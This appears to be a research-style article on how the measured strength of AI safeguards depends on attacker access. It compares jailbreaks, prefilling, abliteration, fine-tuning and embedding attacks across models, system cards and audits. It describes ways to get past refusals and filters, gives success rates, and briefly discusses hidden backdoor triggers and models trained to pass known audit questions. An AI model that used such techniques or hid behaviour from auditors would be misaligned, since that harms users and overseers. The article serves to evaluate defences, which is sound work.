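Suppose that a filter lets through 2% of harmful requests to model A, which answers 90% of those it receives. Another filter lets through half of the harmful requests to model B, which answers only 10% of them. In a chat test, the success rates are

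A: 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%

B: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

Model A looks safer while its filters are in place. If both companies' weights leaked, an attacker could run the models without filters, and the attack success rates would be 90% for Model A and 10% for Model B. This is the simplest cause of a reversal in the ranking, and it can occur whenever one developer relies on filters and another on refusal training.

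Published tests of hosted models contain ranking reversals that may come from separate filters, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't switch the filters off. In tests by Li's team, a fixed prefill succeeded less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.0% versus 12.1%), but disguised requests succeeded more often (63.7% versus 37.7%). Each test used 520 requests, so chance doesn't explain either gap. The researchers suspected that a separate filter was cutting off prefilled answers. If so, a stronger filter on the newer model would fit the results.

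The ranking also reversed in the 2024 test of function calls. In chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safer than GPT-4o, answering 0% of requests compared with 12%. When function calls were optional, it was weaker, answering 34% compared with 2%. Forced calls brought both models to 98%, eliminating the gap. The test had only 50 requests, so the gap of six answers in chat is less certain than the gap of sixteen with optional function calls.

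The controls a provider offers can also determine which attacks are possible. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues broke GPT-4o with a search guided by log-probabilities. Claude's API didn't return log-probabilities, so they broke Claude models with prefilling or transferred strings. Each route reached a 100% success rate. A tester with only the log-probability attack would have ranked Claude as safer, while one with only prefilling would have ranked GPT-4o as safer, because OpenAI had stopped supporting prefilling after GPT-3.5. Both rankings would have reflected the companies' interfaces, not how firmly the models refused. The attacks were also tailored to each model, so the equal scores don't mean the models took equal effort to break.

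### Defences trained against one attack

Training a model against one attack can make it resist that attack and little else. Two defences for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are examples. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and ART, which Kuo and colleagues propose, simulates abliteration. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
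|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR beats ART by 26 points against fine-tuning, and ART beats TAR by 18 points against abliteration. Each defence is best against the attack it simulates. This is stronger evidence of a reversal than most comparisons between different models, because the same researchers tested both defences on the same starting model with the same test set. All the abliteration results are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 requests. If so, the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

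Both attacks need the full weights, so a table with one row for "open-weight access" would hide that the ranking reverses between them. Combining the defences gave the lowest rate against fine-tuning and nearly matched ART alone against abliteration. A developer who published only the fine-tuning results could truthfully claim that TAR was better than ART.

Model rankings can also change within the chat tier. Andriushchenko's guided search succeeded on 12% of requests against R2D2, the open model trained against automatically optimised strings, but a different hand-written template succeeded on 90%. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 510 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, using seven attacks. DeepSeek's models partly resisted automated attacks such as TAP-T,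 in which language models write and refine the prompts, but they were more vulnerable to prompts that people had written. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent across both kinds. The gap between the two families therefore depended on the mix of attacks, even though access stayed the same. The models are old, so these results don't show how the companies' current products compare.

### Unequal effort

Tests also differ in how much effort the attacker makes, and this can reverse a ranking even when the tests use the same models, defences and access. Kuo and colleagues made 96 abliterated versions of each defended model, then measured what an attacker would achieve with fewer versions. The table shows the results on AdvBench when the attacker picks the versions at random.

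| Safeguard | 1 version | 5 versions | 10 versions | 20 versions | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 4% | 16% | 28% | 49% | 96% |
| TAR | 13% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 68% |

With one random version, SEAM looks about three times as safe as TAR. After 20 versions they are nearly level, and after all 96, SEAM has failed almost completely while TAR still blocks about a third of requests. Careful preparation also reverses the ranking: an attacker who chose a single version by first testing it on other requests would reach a success rate of 84% against SEAM and 30% against TAR. The paper elsewhere gives 62% instead of 68% for the full search against TAR, but TAR is well ahead either way.

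Few edits work on SEAM, but the ones that work do so on nearly every request. More edits work a little on TAR, but none works on every request. The ranking of two defences can therefore reverse when one has a few severe weaknesses and the other has many mild ones.

The ranking of models by size also reversed. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters was weaker than the one with 8 billion against prefilling but stronger against abliteration. With ordinary refusal training, a fixed prefill succeeded on 37% of BeaverTails requests to the smaller model and 20% to the larger one, while abliteration succeeded on 59% and 85%. The pattern was the same with SEAM. Part of the abliteration gap may come from the test itself. The researchers tried three strengths for every layer and counted a request as answered if any version of the attack worked, so a model with more layers faced more versions.

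The ranking can also change when an attacker studies each model closely. GPT-OSS-120B resisted general prefills in its reasoning better than Qwen3-Next Thinking did. When Struppek and colleagues wrote prefills to suit each model, the order reversed, and the attacks succeeded 92.2% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The general and tailored prefills went in the same position, but the tailored ones drew on knowledge of how each model usually begins its reasoning.

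### Orders that stay the same

Some comparisons keep their order across tiers, most clearly those between a base model and the chat model its developer made from it by further training (post-training). Hossain and colleagues found that Qwen3 chat models were harder to tamper with than their base versions, while Llama 3 chat models were easier to tamper with than theirs.

Struppek and colleagues tested the same model sizes with plain requests and with prefilling, so results can be compared across three kinds of access. Each cell in the table gives the base model's result first, then the chat model's. The first two columns are success rates on ClearHarm, and the last is the average StrongREJECT score after harmful tampering attacks, graded by a small model trained for the purpose.

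| Model | No prefill | Best prefill strategy | Tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 17.3% → 64.2% | 60.9% → 87.2% | 0.57 → 0.74 |
| Llama 3B | 29.1% → 56.4% | 78.2% → 93.9% | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Llama 8B | 32.4% → 57.5% | 86.6% → 92.7% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.0% → 55.3% | 82.7% → 81.6% | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.8% → 40.8% | 89.4% → 80.4% | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.6% → 14.0% | 89.4% → 74.3% | 0.75 → 0.62 |
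| Qwen3 8B | 42.5% → 17.9% | 93.3% → 68.7% | 0.72 → 0.69 |

In every row, the order of the models is the same in all three columns. The Llama chat models give more harmful answers than their base models whatever access the attacker has, and the Qwen3 chat models give fewer. The gaps often shrink as access grows. At 8 billion parameters, the difference between the Llama models falls from 25 points without prefilling to 6 with it, and after tampering their StrongREJECT scores differ by only 0.03.

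Chat training makes Llama models more harmful because it teaches them to answer requests, and that skill survives tampering. A base model can avoid giving a harmful answer simply by failing to answer. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models and found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama base model never answered a request directly. In nine of its ten replies, it just continued the user's text. At 8 billion parameters, the tampered base and chat models refused equally often, but the chat model's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing.

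In Qwen3, more of the refusal training seems to have survived. After tampering, the 4-billion-parameter chat model still refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for the base model, and its harmful answers were less specific. The 8-billion-parameter chat and base models refused at almost the same rate, 11% and 10%. Hossain and colleagues are cautious about the finding because worst-case scores differed little. For the 4-billion-parameter models, they were 0.85 for chat and 0.89 for base. Nobody outside Alibaba, Qwen's developer, knows exactly how it trained these models to refuse, so the cause of the contrast remains unclear.

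Hossain and colleagues graded the tampered models with both the trained grader and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions, and this result had the same direction with both graders in each family. The Llama result did, however, depend on the set of requests. On the StrongREJECT requests without prefilling, the 8-billion-parameter base and chat models both had a success rate of 38.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter chat model did slightly better than its base. The Qwen3 pattern is therefore more dependable than the Llama one.

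The StrongREJECT score reflects both a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and its skill at answering them, so a weak model can look well protected. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate. The small model was worse at writing harmful answers. A ranking by this score can stay the same across access tiers because one model is less capable at every tier, even if the models' safeguards are equally strong.

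### How much evidence covers three tiers

Most published comparisons cover only two tiers of access, and the seven rows above combine two studies that used different requests and graders. Of the five teams compared here, only Struppek and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues each tested one set of models with plain requests, with prefilling and with edited weights.

Struppek and colleagues tested three models without prefilling, with prefilling, and after abliteration, using abliterated copies that other people had published. Without prefilling, Qwen3-Next Instruct was the weakest, and GPT-OSS-120B tied with Qwen3-Next Thinking for the safest. Under both abliteration and the best prefill strategy, Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted best, Qwen3-Next Instruct came second and GPT-OSS-120B was the weakest, although the prefill gap between the last two is small enough to be chance. In this small comparison,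 then, greater access reversed the order of only Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's abliterated copy also came from a different publisher than the two Qwen copies, so some of the difference after abliteration may reflect a more effective edit.

Kuo and colleagues compared three safeguards on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On BeaverTails, the model with only refusal training was the weakest under plain requests, prefilling and abliteration. SEAM was 3 points ahead of TAR with both plain requests and prefilling but 47 points behind after abliteration, a reversal that could not have been predicted from the first two results.

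None of these three-tier comparisons includes a model that its developer sells only through an API. Outsiders can't edit such a model's weights, so the developer would have to run the test and publish the results.

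## Whether tampering tests predict other attacks

A company that sells a model only through an API can still fine-tune, prune or edit its own copy and measure how easily the safeguards fail. Customers can't carry out those attacks, but some researchers argue that the results are still relevant. Nobody can list every text attack in advance, and these researchers think tampering, as a harsher test, is the best guide to the text attacks that testers haven't found.

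### Testing beyond the expected load

Engineers design structures to carry more than the heaviest load they expect, so a bridge with a safety factor of 2 must hold twice that load. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) lists what this margin protects against: heavier loads than foreseen, weaker materials, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials but not with unknown kinds of failure. An undiscovered jailbreak is one of these, so Che and colleagues propose testing models under stresses at least as extreme as any they will meet in use.

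The analogy has limits because, as Hansson notes, a safety factor typically covers one mechanism. A beam may need one factor for bending and another for fatigue. Similarly, SEAM's protection against fine-tuning did little against abliteration.

Safety margins also assume that more stress is always worse. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe how toxicologists estimate a safe dose for people. In a simple form, the rule is

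safe human dose = highest dose with no observed harm in animals / (10 × 10)

The rule divides the dose that animals tolerate by 10 to allow for differences between animals and people, and by 10 again to allow for unusually sensitive people. If mice tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The rule works only if a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one.

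The matching assumption for language models would be that a text attack is a weaker form of tampering. That holds for access tiers, because anyone who can edit the weights can also send any text. It may not hold for a particular test, because a tester runs only a few fine-tuning jobs and some text attack may do better than all of them.

One kind of tampering, the embedding attack, does include every text attack. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An attacker who can set those numbers freely can reproduce any text of the same length, so the best embedding attack is at least as strong as the best text attack of that length. But *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks nearly always succeed regardless of the defence, so they can't show which model is safer.

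The paper solved this by limiting the attacker to a fraction of the numbers for each token, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. The test then separates strong defences from weak ones again, but it loses its guarantee because the limited attacker can no longer reproduce every text.

### What auditors miss without deep access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues against relying on black-box audits, in which auditors only send inputs and read outputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to behave well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

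Hidden triggers are especially hard to find this way. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only when the input has a feature that is rare in tests and common in use. If the feature appears in one test input in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will all miss it. If 5% of real requests contain the feature, the model will misbehave on one request in 20.

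Casper and colleagues argue that deep access helps auditors find more problems, even when the public will only ever have black-box access. Gradients can lead auditors to unintelligible strings that a person would be unlikely to try. Attacks on activations may reach failures that are hard to trigger with text, because a model represents ideas more abstractly in its activations. Several studies of image models had found that models resistant to activation attacks also tended to resist attacks on the input. In January 2024 it was much less clear whether this was true of language models.

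### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che, Casper and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used eight methods to remove the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a process called unlearning, and saved each resulting model at eight points during training. Adding a version of TAR released by its developers brought the total to 65 models. They then measured how much each of eleven attacks raised each model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

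Five were text attacks. Two used gradients to search for an effective string, one used token probabilities, one had a language model propose strings, and one was a prompt written by a person. The six tampering attacks were:

- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at an inner layer
- pruning, which here deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least
- fine-tuning on harmless text
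- low-rank fine-tuning on biology papers
- full fine-tuning on biology papers

Each text attack had to use the same text for every question, so a rise in accuracy suggested that the model still had the knowledge and that the text wasn't just forcing a particular answer.

The researchers also scored how well each method had worked before any attack:

unlearning score = (fall in biosecurity accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biosecurity accuracy − 25%)

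Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, 45 points below the original 70% on biosecurity questions. Circuit breaking cut biosecurity accuracy by 44 points, to 26%, and general ability by 1 point, so its score is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR cut biosecurity accuracy by 42 points but general ability by 38, so its score is 0.09.

The table shows biosecurity accuracy for the original model and the best version from five of the eight methods. Erasure trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and misdirection disturbs the model's activations on dangerous text.

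| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Text attacks recovered little of the knowledge, while tampering recovered most of it from every model except TAR, which often struggled to write fluently. Tampering also took little compute. The researchers report fine-tuning attacks of 1 to 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. One of the gradient searches took at least 5,120 passes through the model. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

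The table also shows that a tampering result can be a loose estimate of how well text attacks work. On the circuit-breaking model, the best tampering attack gained 40 points and the best text attack gained 2. Misdirection did worse than circuit breaking against text attacks but better against tampering. Comparisons of other models and access tiers show similar reversals.

### Three components and 89% of the variation

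Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out whether the eleven attacks exploit related weaknesses. This method replaces many measurements with a few combined ones and reports how much of the variation they capture. Suppose two attacks produce these gains, in points, on four models:

| Model | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 18 |
| C | 30 | 33 |
| D | 40 | 37 |

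Models that are weak against X are also weak against Y, so each model can be described almost fully by a single number, close to the average of its two gains. This number, the first principal component, explains about 99% of the variation in the table. It would explain about half if the attacks were unrelated and varied equally.

Three components explained 89% of the variation across eleven attacks and 65 models. If the attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain about 27%. The researchers conclude that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

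The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks whose results vary most dominate the calculation. Suppose two fine-tuning attacks each have a variance of 100 and the other nine each have a variance of 5. The total is 245, and the three largest components explain 205/245, or 84%, even if the attacks are all uncorrelated. Something similar may have happened here. Across the best version from each method, the gain from the strongest tampering attack ranged from 8 to 47 points, while the gain from the strongest text attack ranged from 1 to 14. The first component mainly separated the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers from all the others.

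The correlations between pairs of attacks are more direct evidence. Text attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated less, both with each other and with text attacks. Che and colleagues infer that tampering tests models through different mechanisms, which makes it a useful addition to text attacks. The weaker correlations also make it a less reliable substitute for them.

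### How well tampering predicted text attacks

The best of the low-rank and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a text attack that the researchers working on the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models.

Fine-tuning therefore usually gave an upper bound on the success of text attacks. Perturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless data were better at showing which models were more vulnerable to text attacks, since they tended to have larger effects on those models. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's attack, though pruning and fine-tuning on harmless data still predicted its success. A tester who wants both an upper bound and a comparison between models would need both kinds of test.

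Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering results help an evaluator who already has text results. They fitted regressions that predicted the result of the most successful text attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks, and tested them on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using only text attacks and 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) rose from about 59% to 69%.

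Part of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the predictors. They compared the best set of four text attacks with the best set of four drawn from all attacks. The five text attacks allow only 5 such sets, but adding six tampering attacks raises the number to 330. Those 330 include the original 5, so the second result couldn't have been worse than the first.

The researchers also point out that the five best sets of three predictors each included a tampering attack. But only 20 of the 220 possible sets contain no tampering attack, so five sets chosen at random would all include one about 62% of the time.

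Che and colleagues think the regression understates the value of tampering, because their text attacks resemble each other and a new kind of attack might not resemble them. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it. Adding tampering results did not consistently improve the regression's predictions for the average text attack, as opposed to the worst one.

### Limits of the evidence

All 65 models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs, so the 64 successes are far from independent. If each method counts as one case, eight successes out of eight would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31% on new methods.

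The result is also weaker when the questions change. Accuracy on the Institute's own test of dangerous biology correlated with WMDP accuracy at 0.64. After the researchers adjusted for that correlation, WMDP gains from tampering only weakly predicted results on the Institute's test, except when the tampering was pruning or harmless fine-tuning.

Most misuse safeguards rely on refusal, for which there is much less evidence. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse and one uncensored. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on all eight refusal-trained models. Tampering and text results were not clearly correlated, but nine models are too few to show whether a correlation exists. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high percentage is easier to reach with nine models because they can differ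 in at most eight independent ways.

The most serious exception is Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's success on the nine models but did not tend to exceed it. A determined person also uses several turns, so asking a fine-tuned model a single question may not be the harshest test. Running a multi-turn attack on the fine-tuned model would better estimate the highest success rate an attacker could reach.

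We might also expect some mismatch between the two kinds of attack, because a text attack has to work with the safeguards as they are, whereas fine-tuning can damage them in different ways, as Leong and colleagues found when they compared two fine-tuning attacks. Che and colleagues list this among the limits of their study.

### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have repeated the 65-model experiment on a much larger model. Hossain and colleagues ran no text attacks on the larger models they tampered with, so their results can't show whether tampering tests predict the results of text attacks. Testers also have no standard factor for converting results from an 8-billion-parameter model to one with a trillion parameters.

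The nearest evidence on large closed models comes from Murphy and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also worked better in fine-tuning. The correlation is across jailbreaks on the same model, but safety testers usually need to compare models. Knowing that one jailbreak beats another in both settings doesn't show which of two models resists unseen jailbreaks better.

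Research limited to text attacks suggests that strong models are harder to sum up in a few numbers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the average was 78.8%, so a single number describes that model well. Newer and stronger models resisted most of the attacks but had severe weaknesses to a few, which an average would hide. A general measure of fragility is probably least useful for these models, which matter most for misuse.

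Even models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared twelve models, made by post-training each of three base models four times and changing only the random seed. Models that shared a base model had more similar vulnerabilities than models that shared only a training recipe. This difference was largest for jailbreaks written by people and smallest for plain harmful requests. Some vulnerability to particular jailbreaks therefore seems to come from chance in training, which a tampering score is unlikely to reveal. All of Che's models shared a base model, so their results may agree more closely than those of unrelated models would.

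### The dispute over closed models with filters

One objection to using deep access as a proxy is that a customer faces the whole product, including filters and account monitoring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box audits show how a system would behave in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. A tampering score doesn't measure the filters, so two products with very different filters could get the same score even if one is far easier to misuse.

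The counterargument is that testing the whole product reveals little about the model behind it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that filters can hide a model's capabilities and that query limits may prevent statistically significant results. Filters may also fail, and they don't protect a model whose weights have been stolen. The tampering score is the relevant figure after such a theft.

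Black-box tests show how a model behaves only on the inputs that auditors tried, while a tampering test covers some of what they missed. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the 65-model study, Casper (2025) says that fine-tuning elicits harmful abilities at least as well as any other method, even abilities hidden behind an unknown trigger. If so, a model that resisted fine-tuning on a few examples would probably resist text attacks as well. Casper suggests using such a result as the basis of a safety case for closed models, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Cascade result is a reason for caution, because a text attack did about as well as tampering there.

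A developer can allow outside tests without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues propose either an interface that lets auditors run fine-tuning and activation attacks on the model while it stays on the developer's computers, or a secure room on the developer's premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The interface would need careful design, because an auditor could use some internal measurements to reconstruct the weights.

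A tampering test shows more about a filtered product when the model passes than when it fails. If a model answers only 3% of harmful requests after a thorough set of tampering attacks, the product is unlikely to do much worse, even if its filters fail. If the model answers 86%, the product's true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 86%. Almost all current results are failures. Hossain and colleagues found a highly effective attack on every model they tested, and the TAR models that resisted fine-tuning best in Che's study were barely usable. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without data on biological threats come closest to passing.

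## What a safeguard claim can say for each kind of release

A safeguard test supports a claim about attackers who can do no more than the tester could. What attackers can do depends first on how the developer releases the model.

| Release | What attackers can do | Test that supports a claim | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Send messages and documents, continue a conversation | Text attacks on the live product that adapt to its answers | From a blocked request to a model that refuses |
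| API | Also write system prompts, invent earlier turns, define tools and, with some providers, prefill | The same attacks, plus every control the API offers | From the chat product's result to the API |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a private copy | Filters tested on a model whose refusals tuning has removed | From the untuned model's refusal rate to tuned copies |
| Open weights | Everything, in private and without limit | The most dangerous version that a well-equipped team can build | From any refusal rate to the harm the model can do |
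| Stolen weights | The same as open weights, for whoever holds the copy | The same test, plus evidence about the developer's security | From the product's safeguards to the stolen copy |

For a chat product, a developer can truthfully claim that skilled people attacked the live service for a stated time and found no universal jailbreak. For an API, the developer also has to state which kind of account was tested. OpenAI gives vetted security teams a setting called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the limits on cyber work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration exploit for a software flaw with this setting and 2.4% without it. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts that it rates as high-risk, so a tester with such an account might record a lower success rate than an attacker with a new one.

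When customers can fine-tune a model, the developer can usefully claim that a filter stopped a stated share of harmful answers from a version that no longer refuses. With open weights there is no filter to test, so the developer has to claim that, even without refusals, the model's abilities add little to what attackers can already get.

Theft turns a closed model into an open one for the thief. If s is the chance that an attacker obtains the weights, then

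chance of harmful help = (1 − s) × rate against the product + s × rate without safeguards

Suppose the chance of theft, s, is 1%, the product gives harmful help 0.1% of the time and the bare weights give it 90% of the time. The overall rate of harmful help is then about 1%, and theft accounts for nine-tenths of it. Halving the product's rate brings the total to 0.95%, while halving the chance of theft brings it to 0.55%. OpenAI lists its protections for Astra's weights, including encryption, access controls and monitoring for theft, but a reader can't estimate s from that list.

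### Two system cards from one week

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone with filters on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations with looser filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions follow the same arrangement.

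| Test | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Cyber tests on Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | Filters off, with some tests on a version that doesn't refuse |
| Resistance without the production filters | Harmful requests, single and multi-turn | Fixed jailbreaks and multi-turn attackers |
| Full safeguards, in-house attack | Automated attacker with 400 calls, told when a request is blocked | Automated search with access to the model's hidden reasoning and the safeguard policies |
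| Full safeguards, outside attack | One firm spent 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests; another sent over 6,700 prompts | Four firms, told at which stage a request was blocked; no hours given |
| Reported result | No evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak | None from the four firms that met OpenAI's criteria; some from its own searches, which it then addressed |

"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer switched off the filters around a model that still has its refusal training, or it can mean a helpful-only version, which lacks that training too. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 rather than on a helpful-only version, so any refusals would have lowered the scores. The effect can't have been large on one test, in which the model wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 trials. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology for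 OpenAI, left refused questions out of its scores. That corrects for refusals only if the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered.

The default test configuration also changes from one document to the next. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested the model with safeguards unless it said otherwise, while in the September card it chose and labelled a configuration for each test. The choice affects comparisons between versions, since Opus 4.8 outperformed its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards but only matched it with them.

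OpenAI's test of fixed jailbreaks shows how much a model's filters can add to its protection. Attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran those prompts with the production filters off.

| Model | Refused, high-risk biology | Refused, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 91.5% |

In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that blocked 90% of FAR.AI's plain biology requests. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's prompts came from attackers built to beat models like Sol. The two are consistent if Sol's filters provided much of the protection FAR.AI encountered. If someone stole Sol's weights, OpenAI's figure would be more relevant.

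Astra's improvement is in the model itself, so it would remain if the filters were removed, but it would not survive fine-tuning. Even at 97.3%, protection weakens with repeated attempts. If each attempt at a request had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting an answer after about 25 attempts. OpenAI's multi-turn test accounts for this by counting the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

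The companies use different thresholds for reporting a jailbreak. Anthropic rates jailbreaks on how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easily someone can find them and turn them into an attack. Its example of a critical jailbreak rates high on all four, so "no critical severity jailbreak" doesn't rule out serious ones that are hard to find. Anthropic calls this scheme an early draft. OpenAI asked its four firms for jailbreaks that obtain help its policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, so "none found" by the firms doesn't mean that none existed.

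Outside tests of Fable 5.1 also showed that claims about a single product are limited because attackers can combine models. In 74 hours of testing, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and explanations. In four of those sessions, they reached a working exploit with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the parts that made it a weapon. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1 but reports no test of this, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.1 contributed anything.

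Testers often have more access than a customer would. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute helpful-only models, unreleased safeguard prototypes and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the Institute could test parts of the system separately. If testers with this much help find no way past the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from a customer's account. If they succeed, the time they took is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

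Computing figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion of the automated attacks on Astra, compared with over 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers get more from each GPU-hour, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

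In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it used a web browser to practise tasks related to creating a threat. In cybersecurity, it worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data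 and a large computing budget.

The maliciously tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly but didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations.

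This is the right kind of test for an open release, because the conclusion doesn't depend on refusals that attackers can remove in minutes. It is still open to several objections:

- OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and wanted to release the model.
- One team's best effort is a lower bound. Attackers can apply better tuning methods to the same weights years later, and OpenAI can't recall them.
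- The test covered two fields, so it doesn't address fraud, harassment or other harms that need little expertise.
- A comparison with models already available lets risk build up. Ten releases that each raised dangerous ability by 3% would raise it by 34% together, and each could pass. The comparison with o3 avoids this only as long as the threshold stays fixed.

### What official guidance asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. NIST asks developers to anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards and be open about these steps. The second draft recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do.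 OpenAI also used marginal risk to compare gpt-oss with other open models.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (February 2025) deals with safeguards more directly. It sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards that should achieve this.
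3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to keep checking after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are enough.

Step 1 is the most useful for reading claims about safeguards, because a proper description of the attackers has to include their access. But the guidance sets no pass mark, so a developer could follow all five steps with a requirement weak enough for any product to meet.

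### Whether to assume that refusals are gone

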